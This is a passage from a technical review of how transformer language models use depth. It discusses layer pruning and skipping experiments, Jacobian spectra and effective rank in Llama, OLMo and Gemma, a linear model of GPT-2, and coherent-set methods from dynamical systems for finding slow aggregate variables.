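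If later steps of a problem build on earlier ones, harder problems should rely more on late layers. Csordás and colleagues summarise this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance e_l:

d = Σ_l l e_l / Σ_l e_l

Here e_l is the effect of skipping layer l on later tokens. If only layers 10 and 50 mattered, and layer 10 mattered three times as much, d would be 20. The score d did not rise with the difficulty of competition maths problems, or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. However, each difficulty level had only 20 examples, and Curth and colleagues later found some adaptation in their family stories.

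Csordás and colleagues also replaced one token's state at one layer with an average state, to see up to which layer the model still needed the original. In a simple arithmetic question, all the numbers stayed important until about the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, and those used in later steps didn't stay important any deeper into the model than the others. The model therefore doesn't seem to finish one step before starting the next.

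To see what extra layers do, they trained linear maps from the states of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B to those of the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of the small model corresponds to about layer 24 of the large one. Like Liu and colleagues' angles, this suggests that a deeper network takes smaller steps along the same path, as the differential-equation reading predicts. But the test covered only one pair of models, and the larger one is also much wider.

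Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated most of these tests on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions that learned from DeepSeek-R1 to write long chains of reasoning before answering. The table gives results on AIME24, a set of difficult competition problems. The "sign change" is the depth at which updates begin to point along the state instead of against it. "Lens halfway" is the depth at which the mismatch between the logit lens and the final prediction falls below half its maximum. Both are given as fractions of the model's total depth.

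| Model | Layers | Sign change | Lens halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| 7B reasoning version | 28 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 48 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 14B reasoning version | 48 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 32B reasoning version | 64 | 0.73 | 0.91 |

These points vary little with model size or reasoning training, and easier tasks gave similar values. Hu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models improve by writing longer outputs rather than by using more layers per token. But the measures are crude. On GSM8K, the lens measure put the halfway point of the smallest reasoning model at 7 per cent of its depth. That figure is probably unreliable, as Hu and colleagues describe the metrics as somewhat unstable.

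The two columns also give different starting points for refinement. In the 32B models, 11 to 15 layers lie between the sign change and the point where the logit lens is halfway to the final prediction. Either much of the prediction forms after the sign change, or the logit lens decodes the intermediate states poorly.

Qwen 3 32B does not follow this pattern. Csordás and colleagues found that its early layers seem to collect information from earlier tokens without building on one another. A single layer, around layer 40, then combines much of that information.

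They also trained small models from scratch on arithmetic. One of these, MoEUT, reuses its layers and is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many alternative subnetworks. In the few examples they examined, all the models used more depth for later steps, and MoEUT did so most clearly. A transformer therefore doesn't have to use a fixed depth of processing. But MoEUT has only 244 million parameters and reuses its layers, so it provides little evidence about large mixture-of-experts models with separate layers.

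### Layers that knowledge tests do not miss

Engineers remove layers from trained models to reduce the computation needed to run them. A common method, ShortGPT, removes the layers whose output points in nearly the same direction as their input. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) applied it to Qwen3-8B in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, declined only gradually. On AIME24, a set of competition math problems, accuracy collapsed after one layer was removed and was close to zero once a tenth were gone.

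With one layer removed, Qwen3-8B still improved as the limit on its thinking tokens rose from 512 to 8,192, but with two or three removed it barely did. Retraining on 10,000 worked solutions helped but did not close the gap. In a smaller reasoning model, removing one layer was enough to make the model repeat the same deduction in a loop.

Part of this contrast comes from the length of the answers. If removing a layer adds a 0.1 per cent risk of a fatal mistake per token, a one-token answer avoids such a mistake 99.9 per cent of the time, but a 5,000-token solution does so only 0.7 per cent of the time. A collapse in accuracy on long problems therefore does not show that the missing layer was important for reasoning within a single pass.

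*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing only the first token of answers to questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?". Removing one layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B substantially lowered accuracy on 200 such questions, so the damage does occur within a single pass. The critical layers differ from model to model. Removing layer 23 from Qwen2.5-7B caused many bracket-matching errors in code, but most single-layer deletions did little harm to summaries of news articles in all three models tested. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports sharp drops on GSM8K after removing single middle or deep layers from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

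Retraining restores knowledge more easily than calculation. After Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama's layers and retrained the rest on the original model's own answers, it recovered about 90 per cent of its accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but only 63 per cent on tasks that required written solutions. Retraining all the weights specifically on GSM8K gave these results:

| Model | Intact | Best after pruning and retraining |
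|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | 11.3% |

A layer can thus barely change the state's direction and still supply something the calculation needs. This matters for aggregation, because a reduced description could reproduce the state to within a few per cent of its length and still lose the answer. The loss would barely show in an average over ordinary text, because most tokens do not depend on arithmetic.

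### Predictions and results

The three readings make similar predictions for skips and swaps. They differ more on copied layers, how later updates respond to a skip, and what happens in deeper models. The table assumes that steps are small in the differential equation reading, that layers correct one shared estimate in the refinement reading, and that paths are mostly short and separate in the path reading.

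| Intervention | Differential equation | Refinement | Paths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip one middle layer | Small error | Small error, which later layers reduce | Small error, since half the paths remain | Usually small, but some layers are critical for arithmetic and code |
| Swap two neighbours | Smaller error than a skip | Small error | Small error, only in paths through both layers | Milder than a skip |
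| Reverse or shuffle the middle | Error grows with the number of layers | Mild if the corrections are alike | Mild | Gradual decline, steepest for maths and reasoning |
| Run the middle in parallel and average | State stops short, and more passes help | Too little correction, and more passes help | Only short paths remain, at reduced strength | Better than skipping, and more passes help |
| Replace the middle with copies of the centre layer | Mild if the rule hardly changes | Mild if the corrections are alike | Harmful if the layers do different work | Worst of all the changes |
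| Repeat late layers once | State moves too far | Little change, or a better estimate | No clear prediction | More confident predictions and some better scores |
| Skip a layer and compare later updates | Small changes | Later layers compensate | Almost no change | Large changes in the first half, small ones in the second |
| Give the model a harder problem | No clear prediction | More layers needed | No clear prediction | Usually no change, with some exceptions |
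| Compare a shallow and a deep model | Layers match at equal relative depth | Extra layers polish the final estimate | No fixed match between layers | Layers match at equal relative depth in the one pair tested |

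## Measured rates of change across depth

Skipping a layer changes the state a great deal at once. Rates of decay concern much smaller disturbances, and a layer Jacobian describes what one layer does to them: if a small change δ enters layer l, J_l δ comes out. To follow the change further, one multiplies the Jacobians of successive layers, each taken at the state that the text produces there:

change after layer m = J_m … J_(l+1) J_l δ

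### Why eigenvalues can mislead

In the earlier example with p and q, the two modes were at right angles, so no disturbance could grow while both eigenvalues were below one. A non-normal matrix behaves differently. Take the rule

p_new = 0.8p + 2q

q_new = 0.5q

Its eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.5, so every disturbance dies out in the end. But a disturbance of size 1 in q first grows:

| Steps | p | q |
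|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2.58 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 1.98 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.000001 |

The two modes of this rule are only 8.5 degrees apart. The starting disturbance is the sum of two long vectors, one along each mode, that point in nearly opposite directions and almost cancel. The fast one shrinks first, so it no longer cancels the slow one. The disturbance peaks at the second step and then shrinks, but it does not fall below its starting size until the ninth. A six-layer network would therefore end with a larger disturbance than it began with.

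If the rule changes from layer to layer, the growth can continue through the whole stack. Suppose every second layer uses the transposed rule, p_new = 0.8p and q_new = 2p + 0.5q, which has the same eigenvalues. Alternating the two rules multiplies one disturbance by 4.86 every two layers. The eigenvalues of single layers therefore do not give the decay rates in a stack whose layers have different weights.

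Singular values are more useful for this. A matrix maps certain input directions to output directions, and each singular value is the scaling factor for one such pair. For the rule above, the singular values are 2.20 and 0.18. The singular values of the full product of Jacobians measure the scaling over many layers. Their logarithms divided by the number of layers are the finite-time Lyapunov exponents, which *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* also uses for depth. A direction that the stack stretches 20-fold over 32 layers has an exponent of 0.094, or growth of about 10 per cent per layer.

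The effective rank summarises all the singular values σ_i in one number:

p_i = σ_i² / Σ_j σ_j²

effective rank = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i)

The effective rank equals 4 if four directions pass with equal strength and the rest vanish. For the four-state chain, it is 3.0 after one step and 2.0 after five, which is the number of group totals. A reduction to a few aggregate variables should therefore produce a low effective rank. But a low effective rank does not imply such a reduction, because the formula uses only relative sizes. A matrix that stretches 7 of 4,096 directions 1,000-fold and leaves the other 4,089 unchanged has an effective rank of 7.1, even though no direction has vanished.

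### Jacobians of three language models

The most detailed measurements come from Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*. They computed the Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, which have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, and in Gemma 4 E4B, which has 42 layers and 2,560 numbers per token. The inputs were the last-token states from 1,000 Wikipedia passages. For OLMo, they repeated the work before pretraining, a third of the way through it and at the end. The untrained model is a control, since any pattern in it comes from the architecture, not training.

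In Llama, the condition number (the largest singular value divided by the smallest) is about a million in layers 0 to 4, between 100 and 1,000 in layers 5 to 19, and 100,000 to a million in layers 20 to 31. The layers at both ends nearly erase some directions, while the middle layers scale directions more evenly. In those middle layers, only 17 to 30 per cent of the modes grow. OLMo and Gemma follow similar patterns.

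Self-alignment also shows a trend across the whole depth. It measures the overlap between the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most and the 64 output directions it maps them to. A symmetric matrix scores 1, and unrelated directions score about 0.016 (0.025 in Gemma).

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
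| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

Fernando and Guitchounts describe this as a drift from rotation to near-symmetry, though "rotation" is a loose word for the early layers. A pure rotation is a normal matrix and preserves every length, so its condition number is 1. Llama's early layers stretch some directions a million times more than others and are strongly non-normal. On a scale from 0 for a normal matrix to a maximum of 1, they reach 0.91, about the same as the two-number rule above. The score falls to 0.47 by the late layers.

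The near-symmetry of the late layers comes mostly from the residual addition, which adds the identity matrix to the Jacobian of each layer's update. In Llama, the update's Jacobian alone has a self-alignment below about 0.20 at every depth. Its size relative to the full Jacobian falls from 0.96 to 0.52 with depth, so the identity, which is perfectly symmetric, makes up a growing share of the total. The low self-alignment of the updates is what one would expect if the identity supplied the symmetry, although the paper presents it as evidence against this explanation. The untrained OLMo also fits the explanation, because its Jacobians beyond the first layer are close to the identity and almost symmetric. Training then makes those of the early and middle layers less so.

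About 98 per cent of the eigenvalues in every model come in complex pairs, and for each pair the layer rotates a plane of directions as well as stretching it. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that transformers route information through rotating modes at every depth. But by this measure the trained models are no more rotational than chance. A real n × n matrix with independent, normally distributed entries has on average only about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues. For n = 4,096 that is 51, so almost 99 per cent are complex, and adding the identity does not change the count. A pair also counts as complex however slowly it rotates, so eigenvalues of 0.98 ± 0.001i would be included even though they would rotate a disturbance by only 0.06 degrees per layer.

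These spectra are limited evidence about rates because the eigenvalues belong to the average of 1,000 Jacobians. A mode of the average can decay even when no individual Jacobian shrinks any vector. For example, rotating a vector 60 degrees to the left or to the right preserves its length, but the average of the two rotations halves it. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* compared averaged and individual Jacobians from the middle to the end of four open models and found that their singular values can differ greatly. The modes that shrink in Llama's middle layers may partly reflect such cancellation between texts.

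Second, each layer received the token on its own, so attention gave it a weight of 1 and the queries and keys had no effect. In a real text, the token would share that weight with earlier tokens, and a disturbance could also change how the weight is divided.

### The bottleneck over the whole stack

The product of all the layer Jacobians has an effective rank of 6.7 for Llama, 5.9 for Gemma and about 42 for the trained OLMo. It is 326 for the untrained OLMo, so training lowers OLMo's effective rank roughly eightfold. The paper reports a drop of two orders of magnitude, which fits only a comparison with a single untrained layer, whose effective rank is 4,006. The calculation kept at most 512 directions for Llama and for OLMo's products, so the untrained OLMo's 326 may be too low and the true effect of training larger.

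Fernando and Guitchounts interpret the result to mean that about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive to the end. Their other results suggest instead that a few directions grow enormously. Effective rank falls most steeply in the early layers, where the leading eigenvalues are large, and non-normality increases the size of the product by several orders of magnitude. The remaining directions could shrink, stay the same or grow a little, and the effective rank would hardly change. Distinguishing these cases would require the singular values themselves, measured relative to the growth of the residual stream, because later layers normalise their input.

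They also tested how much of the bottleneck depends on non-normality. In suitable coordinates at right angles, any matrix takes a triangular form like the rule above, with its eigenvalues on the diagonal and the non-normal part on one side of it (the 2 in the example). They multiplied this part by a factor in every layer, left the eigenvalues alone, and recomputed the product:

| Model | Non-normal part removed | As trained | Doubled |
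|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

Replacing the non-normal part with random numbers of the same total size raised the effective rank to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo, so the learned pattern matters, not just its size. Non-normality explains part of the low effective rank but not all of it, since Llama's is only about 45 even without it.

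A low effective rank also does not mean that the states of different texts lie in a few dimensions. A Jacobian describes how strongly the model would respond to a disturbance in each direction, and texts may rarely vary in the directions where the response is strongest. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* proves that the strongest directions of its averaged Jacobian can account for arbitrarily much or arbitrarily little of the variation in the states.

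### Whether one layer's output feeds the next

If each layer amplified the same directions as the previous one, growth would compound quickly. Fernando and Guitchounts tested whether this happens by comparing the 64 strongest output directions of each layer with the 64 strongest input directions of the next. In Llama the average overlap is 0.016, exactly the level expected by chance. The trained OLMo reaches 0.032, twice the chance level, and Gemma is slightly below chance. With the identity removed, OLMo's overlap rises to between 0.09 and 0.15 in layers 6 to 14, but Llama shows no such peak.

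These results are compatible with Kim and Lim's finding of strong dependence between neighbouring layers, because the next layer can respond to an update through any of its thousands of input directions, not only the strongest 64.

In *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) studied more than 30 language models and found that training aligns the Jacobians of different layers, most strongly those of neighbours. The untrained models showed no such alignment. This appears to contradict Fernando and Guitchounts, but they compare one layer's outputs with the next layer's inputs, whereas Aubry, Meng and colleagues compare output directions with output directions and input directions with input directions.

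Both results can hold at once. Suppose that *a* and *b* are directions at right angles, and that two successive layers each measure the state's component along *a* and add that amount of *b*. The layers read the same direction and write the same direction, so they are fully aligned in Aubry's sense. Yet the first layer's output contains no *a*, so it does not affect what the second layer adds, and the overlap that Fernando and Guitchounts measure is zero. This arrangement also fits Jeong and colleagues' results on Llama's weights and Liu and colleagues' account of layers that average out one another's errors.

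The methods differ in other ways. Aubry and colleagues leave out the identity and compute the Jacobians in the full context of a prompt. Their score also needs care. To compare layers l and l′, they express the Jacobian of layer l in the K strongest output and input directions of layer l′, which gives a K-by-K matrix A. If the layers are aligned, A is close to S, the diagonal matrix of layer l's own K largest singular values. The score is

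coupling = 1 − ‖A − S‖ / (sum of the K singular values)

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. If the layers are unrelated, A is close to zero. With K equal singular values, the score is then 1 − 1/√K, which is 0.68 for K = 10 and 0.95 for K = 410. Only differences from this baseline indicate alignment, and the baseline itself depends on how evenly the layer spreads its stretching. This affects the paper's best-known result, a correlation between average coupling and benchmark scores with an R² of 0.80, because some of the variation between models may come from the baseline. The plots of A are more direct evidence. They show a clear diagonal in trained models and none in untrained ones.

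Aubry and colleagues also measured how straight a token's path is by scaling every step to length 1 and dividing the number of steps by the distance from start to finish. A straight line scores 1, and a random walk of 32 steps typically scores about 5.7. Trained models averaged 4.25 and untrained ones 6.54, so training straightens the path, but it is still closer to a random walk than to a straight line. Aubry and colleagues suggest that aligned Jacobians also explain why the stream grows roughly exponentially with depth in most of the models. Exponential growth would require each layer to amplify what earlier layers wrote, but in the example with a and b, the second layer only adds the same vector again, so the growth is linear.

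Farid measured the stretching during training in Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-160M (12 layers). The Jacobians cover the streams of all the tokens in a 16-token context, so unlike those of Fernando and Guitchounts, they include the effect of one token on another. For each layer, Farid took the largest singular value and divided out the growth of the stream itself. The logarithm of this stretch, averaged over layers, rose during training from 0.59 to 2.17 in Pythia-160M (from a factor of about 1.8 to nearly 9) and from 0.75 to 2.32 in Pythia-70M.

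The exponent for the whole stack changed far less, rising from 0.45 to 0.58 per layer in Pythia-160M. Over 12 layers, an exponent of 0.58 gives a total stretch of about 1,000, whereas multiplying the individual layers' largest stretches would give around 50 trillion. Farid's measure of coherence, which is 1 if every layer passes its most stretched direction to the next layer's most sensitive one, fell from 0.52 to 0.22. This agrees with the near-chance overlap in the larger models.

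Some of the thousandfold stretch is growth of the stream, because Farid subtracts that growth from the single-layer figures but not from the figure for the whole stack. *Chaos in reason* cites work by Tomihari and colleagues in which normalisation keeps the largest exponent close to zero, so that disturbances neither explode nor vanish. The largest exponent describes only the direction that grows fastest. The rest of the spectrum determines whether the other directions decay and whether there is a gap between fast and slow ones.

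### Groups of entries that vary together

Jacobians can also show whether the entries of the residual stream form groups. Fernando and Guitchounts looked for candidate groups by recording which entries rise and fall together across the 1,000 passages. They kept each entry's 20 strongest correlations, positive or negative, and used a standard algorithm to divide the resulting network into communities. They repeated this before the attention step and before the MLP of every layer, and found between 6 and 87 communities each time. The further apart two layers are, the less their communities resemble each other, with no sharp break at any depth.

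We would expect gradual change when each layer adds to the stream without replacing it. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) found that a stream entry's values before and after each attention or MLP step in Llama 3.1 8B typically have a correlation above 0.8, even in the earliest layers. A correlation of 0.8 can still occur with large updates, since an update uncorrelated with the entry would produce it if the update's standard deviation were three-quarters of the entry's. Over the last third of the layers, the update vectors get longer while the correlations continue to rise.

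Entries in one community need not influence one another, since they may all respond to the same feature of the text. The 2026 paper therefore tested the communities against the Jacobians. It replaced each community by the suitably scaled sum of its entries and computed how much of a layer's Jacobian a map from sums to sums can reproduce. This is close to the aggregate matrix of Simon and Ando. The communities reproduced more than random groups of the same sizes, but the margin was largest in the untrained OLMo, where it appeared in all 32 layers. An untrained layer mostly copies its input, so any groups that persist from one layer to the next may do well on this test without learned structure. Even groups that beat random ones may reproduce little of the Jacobian. For a layer that copied its input exactly, 87 sums would reproduce only 87/4,096 of the Jacobian's squared size, about 2 per cent.

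Training does create one link between the groups and the Jacobians. It involves boundary entries, which correlate strongly with several groups. In the untrained OLMo, layers respond to disturbances in these entries as they do to disturbances in any others. A third of the way through training, 14 of the 32 layers respond significantly more strongly to boundary entries, and by the end 24 do. Llama shows the effect in 16 layers. In Gemma, 4 of the 42 layers amplify boundary entries and 13 suppress them. The suppressing layers are early and middle ones with low self-alignment. The differences are moderate, but in most of the layers where the effect is significant, disturbances to boundary entries matter more than average. This goes against a simple picture of weakly coupled groups, in which the entries that connect groups would have little effect.

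### A 32-number model of GPT-2

Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, built a small linear model and tested it against GPT-2. They chose a concept, such as toxicity, irony or sentiment, and found its direction at each layer of GPT-2 from the difference between the average states of two classes of text. Adding a little of this direction to the last token's state at layer k shifts the final state along the concept. The gain of layer k is the size of this shift per unit added, and the linear model is used to predict the gain of every layer.

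The predictor tracks 32 numbers from layer to layer instead of the full state, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 and 1,280 in GPT-2-large. One of the 32 is the component along the concept, and the others cover directions that an injected disturbance tends to reach. Each layer has its own 32-by-32 matrix, derived from the layer's Jacobian for the prompt. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured gains was 0.77 for GPT-2, 0.81 for GPT-2-medium and 0.995 for GPT-2-large. The ordinary correlations were 0.68, 0.74 and 0.997, so in GPT-2-large the predictions match the shape of the curve as well as the order of the layers.

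The gains also show how to spread an intervention over several layers. If two layers have gains of 3 and 1, and the target shift is 10, injecting 3 at the first and 1 at the second produces that shift with an energy (the sum of squares) of 10, compared with 12.5 for equal injections of 2.5 and 100 for injecting only at the second layer. In GPT-2-large, schedules computed this way often needed between a half and a fifth of the energy of equal injections at every layer.

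But 32 numbers are enough partly because the experiment predicts only a single output. In any linear system with one output, a single number per layer, the component of the disturbance along the direction to which the output responds, predicts that output exactly. This direction exists however complicated the rest of the system is, although finding it requires the full Jacobians. The test therefore shows that GPT-2-large responds almost linearly to small injections and that the 32 chosen directions capture the relevant part of the response, but not that the state as a whole moves in 32 dimensions. The directions also differ between layers, so the numbers do not describe fixed groups of variables.

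Nettasinghe and Joseph held the states of all other tokens fixed and followed only the last one, so nothing could spread through the text. They read out one concept at a time. The trend with model size is based on three models from 2019, the largest with 36 layers, and it did not hold for every individual task.

### Slow modes of the data

Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Relevant and Irrelevant*, start from data whose slow and fast modes they know, whereas the measurements above all start from the network. They generated sequences of 16 symbols from a Markov chain and trained a six-layer transformer, with one attention head per layer, to fill in missing symbols. In one of the two chains they used, the present symbol carries information about symbols many places away. In the other, almost all of that information is gone after one step. For comparison, they trained a network with the same MLPs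 but no attention, which processes each position separately.

They borrow their framework from renormalisation, a method in physics for finding which details of a system still matter at larger scales. They predict that the transformer will preserve disturbances along slow modes of the chain for more layers than disturbances along fast ones. To test this, they added a small multiple of one mode to the first symbol and measured the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed states at each layer, defined as 1 minus their cosine. The decay length is the number of layers over which this distance falls to 37 per cent. A dash marks a poor fit.

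| Chain | Eigenvalue of the mode | Decay length, transformer | Decay length, no attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long memory | 0.862 | 6.84 | 2.18 |
| | 0.808 | 3.95 | 2.16 |
| | 0.672 | 6.21 | 2.32 |
| | 0.302 | 4.21 | 2.10 |
| | 0.137 | 6.58 | 1.78 |
| | 0.020 | 1.27 | – |
| Short memory | 0.062 | 1.39 | 1.79 |
| | 0.042 | 1.31 | – |
| | 0.027 | 0.95 | 2.22 |
| | 0.002 | 0.60 | 3.45 |

In the transformer with the long-memory chain, the slowest mode lasts more than five times as long as the fastest. The modes in between are poorly ordered by eigenvalue, and one with an eigenvalue of 0.137 lasts almost as long as the slowest. Across usable modes, the correlation between eigenvalue and decay length is only 0.44. The network without attention removes every mode at about the same rate.

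The paper reports that with the short-memory chain, the transformer removes disturbances faster than the network without attention, whereas with the long-memory chain it preserved them for longer. Slow modes still tend to outlast fast ones within the transformer, with a correlation of 0.55, but the difference has little practical use for the short-memory chain, which contains almost nothing worth remembering.

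The effective rank of the states themselves, rather than of a Jacobian, also depends on the data. Haggi-Mani and Rish compute it from the unsquared singular values. With the short-memory chain, the transformer's effective rank falls from 15.5 to 2.7 over the six layers. With the long-memory chain, it rises from 12.9 to 25.4 in the first layer and stays near that level. The same architecture can compress its states or keep them spread out, depending on what the task requires.

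These results give the clearest sign that a transformer can learn different decay rates for different kinds of information, but the rates are rough. A decay length of 6.84 comes from a fit to only six layers, over which the distance falls to about 42 per cent of its initial size. For small disturbances, the distance is proportional to the square of the angle between the two states, so the angle decays half as fast. Each injected mode of the chain excites a mixture of the network's own modes, and Haggi-Mani and Rish accept that the fitted rate describes the mixture. This mixing may explain why the order is so uneven.

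## Whether depth can stand in for separated time scales

A residual network can appear to have many slow variables without having the gap between fast and slow ones that aggregation requires. Suppose that each layer multiplies every mode by a factor between 0.94 and 0.96. The fastest mode then loses half its size in 11 layers and the slowest in 17. After 32 layers, 14 per cent of the fastest mode remains and 27 per cent of the slowest. The modes decay at such similar rates that none settles well before the others, so there is no layer at which one could drop some variables and keep the rest.

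The separation of time scales depends on the ratio of the decay rates, where a mode's rate is minus the logarithm of its factor per step. In this example the ratio is 0.0619/0.0408, or about 1.5. In the four-state chain, it is 0.926/0.0202, or about 46. When the chain's fast mode has shrunk to 1 per cent of its original size, 90 per cent of the slow mode remains. With a ratio of 10, 63 per cent of the slow mode would remain at that point, and with a ratio of 1.5, only 5 per cent would.

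Splitting each layer into two smaller ones halves both rates and leaves their ratio unchanged. If we split each step of the chain into ten, the factors 0.396 and 0.98 become 0.912 and 0.998. Both are now close to one, as in a network with small updates, but the separation is as wide as before. We therefore can't tell from eigenvalues near one whether the time scales are separated.

Overlapping time scales can cause large prediction errors. In *Top-Level Operational Equilibrium*, Casamayor Pujol, Rouska and Sedlak (2026) study when the total number of jobs in a computer service is enough to predict how the service will respond to a change. In one of their models, an autoscaler adds and removes servers as the load varies. Predictions based on the total were wrong by at least 41 per cent of the true long-run response, and by 190 per cent when the autoscaler's reaction time was close to the time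 the total took to settle.

### When the groups change

As the two-number example showed, a gap at every step can vanish when the rule changes. In the chain, it vanishes when the groups change. Let the odd steps of the chain use the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and the even steps the groups {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Each step is nearly decomposable, with the same factors as before. Apart from the fixed total, three differences describe the state completely:

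| Difference | Odd step | Even step | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + 2) − (3 + 4) | 0.98 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| (1 + 3) − (2 + 4) | 0.396 | 0.98 | 0.388 |
| (1 + 4) − (2 + 3) | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.157 |

Each step removes most of what the other preserves. No difference keeps more than 39 per cent of its size over two steps, or 0.9 per cent over ten, whereas in the original chain a difference could keep 82 per cent over ten. The ratio of the rates has dropped from 46 to about 2.

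Now suppose that the walkers in states 2 and 3 swap places at the end of each step. The walkers from {1, 2} are then in states 1 and 3, where the next step mixes them. Two steps multiply the difference between the groups by 0.98², or about 0.96, so the slow mode survives. An observer who tracked only the total in states 1 and 2 would miss it. If all the walkers start evenly split between those states, that total falls to 50 per cent after one step, although 99 per cent of the walkers are still in their group, which is now in states 1 and 3.

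Different weights in each layer therefore don't rule out aggregation. The groups can change from layer to layer, as long as one can track them.

Froyland, Lloyd and Santitissadeekorn (2009), in *Coherent sets for nonautonomous dynamical systems*, give an example in which a slow mode survives even though the sequence of maps never repeats. They apply four maps of a circle in an order taken from the binary digits of 1/√3. Some of the maps include a quarter turn, and the turns fit together so that most of a half circle moves as a block. Over 20 steps, the slowest difference kept about 84 per cent of its size per step and the next slowest about 46 per cent, so the second decayed about 4.5 times as fast. For one step, their algorithm found an interval that kept 89.0 per cent of its contents, more than the 84.3 per cent kept by the half circle they had built in.

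Following a group is too easy if anything counts as one. As Froyland and colleagues note, any set of points can be followed by defining its later positions as wherever the system carries them. Nothing ever leaves such a set, whatever the system does, so we learn nothing about the system by following it. Every network has a similarly trivial aggregate: the change that a small disturbance will eventually cause in the output. To first order, this change has the same value at every layer, but calculating it requires the Jacobians of all the remaining layers. A useful group has to be simple enough to identify without running the rest of the network, and it has to survive small errors.

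### Tools for a changing rule

Froyland and colleagues point out that when a sequence of matrices never repeats, its growing and shrinking directions are generally not the eigenvectors of any matrix. The available substitutes are finite-time growth rates, the singular vectors of Jacobian products, and finite-time coherent sets.

Aggregation would require the finite-time growth rates, or Lyapunov exponents, over a range of layers to form two clusters after subtracting the growth of the stream itself. For example, if the details in a 60-layer model are to fall to 5 per cent within 20 layers while half of the slow variable remains at the end, the fast modes would have to be multiplied by at most 0.86 per layer and the slow ones by at least 0.988, so their decay rates would differ by a factor of about 13. The gap between the clusters should also appear in overlapping ranges, such as layers 5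 to 25 and 15 to 35, because a gap found in only one range could disappear in the next, as in the alternating chain.

Growth rates do not identify groups. *Transport in time-dependent dynamical systems* (Froyland, Santitissadeekorn and Monahan, 2010) notes that in fluids, the lines along which neighbouring particles separate fastest are not always the strongest barriers to mixing, and that the result can depend on how long one follows the flow.

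The singular vectors of the product show which input directions survive and where they end up. For a slow variable to persist, the directions that come out of one range of layers must be among those that the next range preserves. The 2009 paper on coherent sets runs such a check by computing the slow direction separately at two successive steps and testing whether the system carries the first onto the second. In the circle example, the basic calculation used a window of 20 steps, which would take up most of a 32-layer model.

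Fernando and Guitchounts found near-chance overlap between neighbouring layers when they compared the 64 directions that each layer stretches most. This result does not rule out a slow variable, which may be a direction that every layer leaves almost unchanged and so need not be among those 64.

Finite-time coherent sets look for the groups directly. A coherent pair consists of a set of states at the start and an equally large set at the end, such that nearly everything in the first set ends up in the second. To find one, Froyland and colleagues divide the space into small boxes. Let P_ij be the share of points from box i that end in box j, p_i the share of all points that start in box i, and q_j the share that end in box j. They then compute the singular values of the matrix

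M_ij = √p_i P_ij / √q_j

The largest singular value is always 1 because the total is fixed. The singular vectors of the second largest, σ₂, suggest how to divide the boxes into two sets at the start and two at the end. Froyland (2012), in *An analytic framework for identifying finite-time coherent sets in time-dependent dynamical systems*, proves that the shares that the two sets retain add up to at most 1 + σ₂. For the chain with moving groups, σ₂ is 0.96 over two steps, so the groups can keep at most 98 per cent of their walkers on average, and they reach this limit. For the alternating chain, σ₂ is 0.388 and the limit is 69 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The starting and final sets need not overlap, so the method can follow groups that move.

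The method also needs noise, because under a deterministic, reversible rule every set keeps all its points and looks perfectly coherent. Froyland shows that only random disturbances bring the singular values below one. *Computation and optimal perturbation of finite-time coherent sets for aperiodic flows* (2019) describes coherent sets as those that mostly return to themselves after a noisy run forwards and then backwards. For a transformer, the noise would have to match the acceptable error, and a different noise level could give different sets.

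In a two-dimensional model of stratospheric winds, Froyland and colleagues used 28,200 boxes and followed 400 points from each for ten days. They found a division into two regions that a map of growth rates did not clearly show. This method does not carry over directly to a transformer, because dividing each entry of a 4,096-entry state into two intervals would give 2^4096 boxes. One would first have to project the states onto a few directions, and a poor choice of directions could hide the sets.

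The sets would also consist of states rather than stream entries. One region might contain the states of most texts about France, and the aggregate variable would be a label for the region. Evidence for such an aggregate would be a few singular values near one followed by a clear drop, and regions that match across overlapping ranges of layers and on new texts.

### The five conditions in a standard transformer

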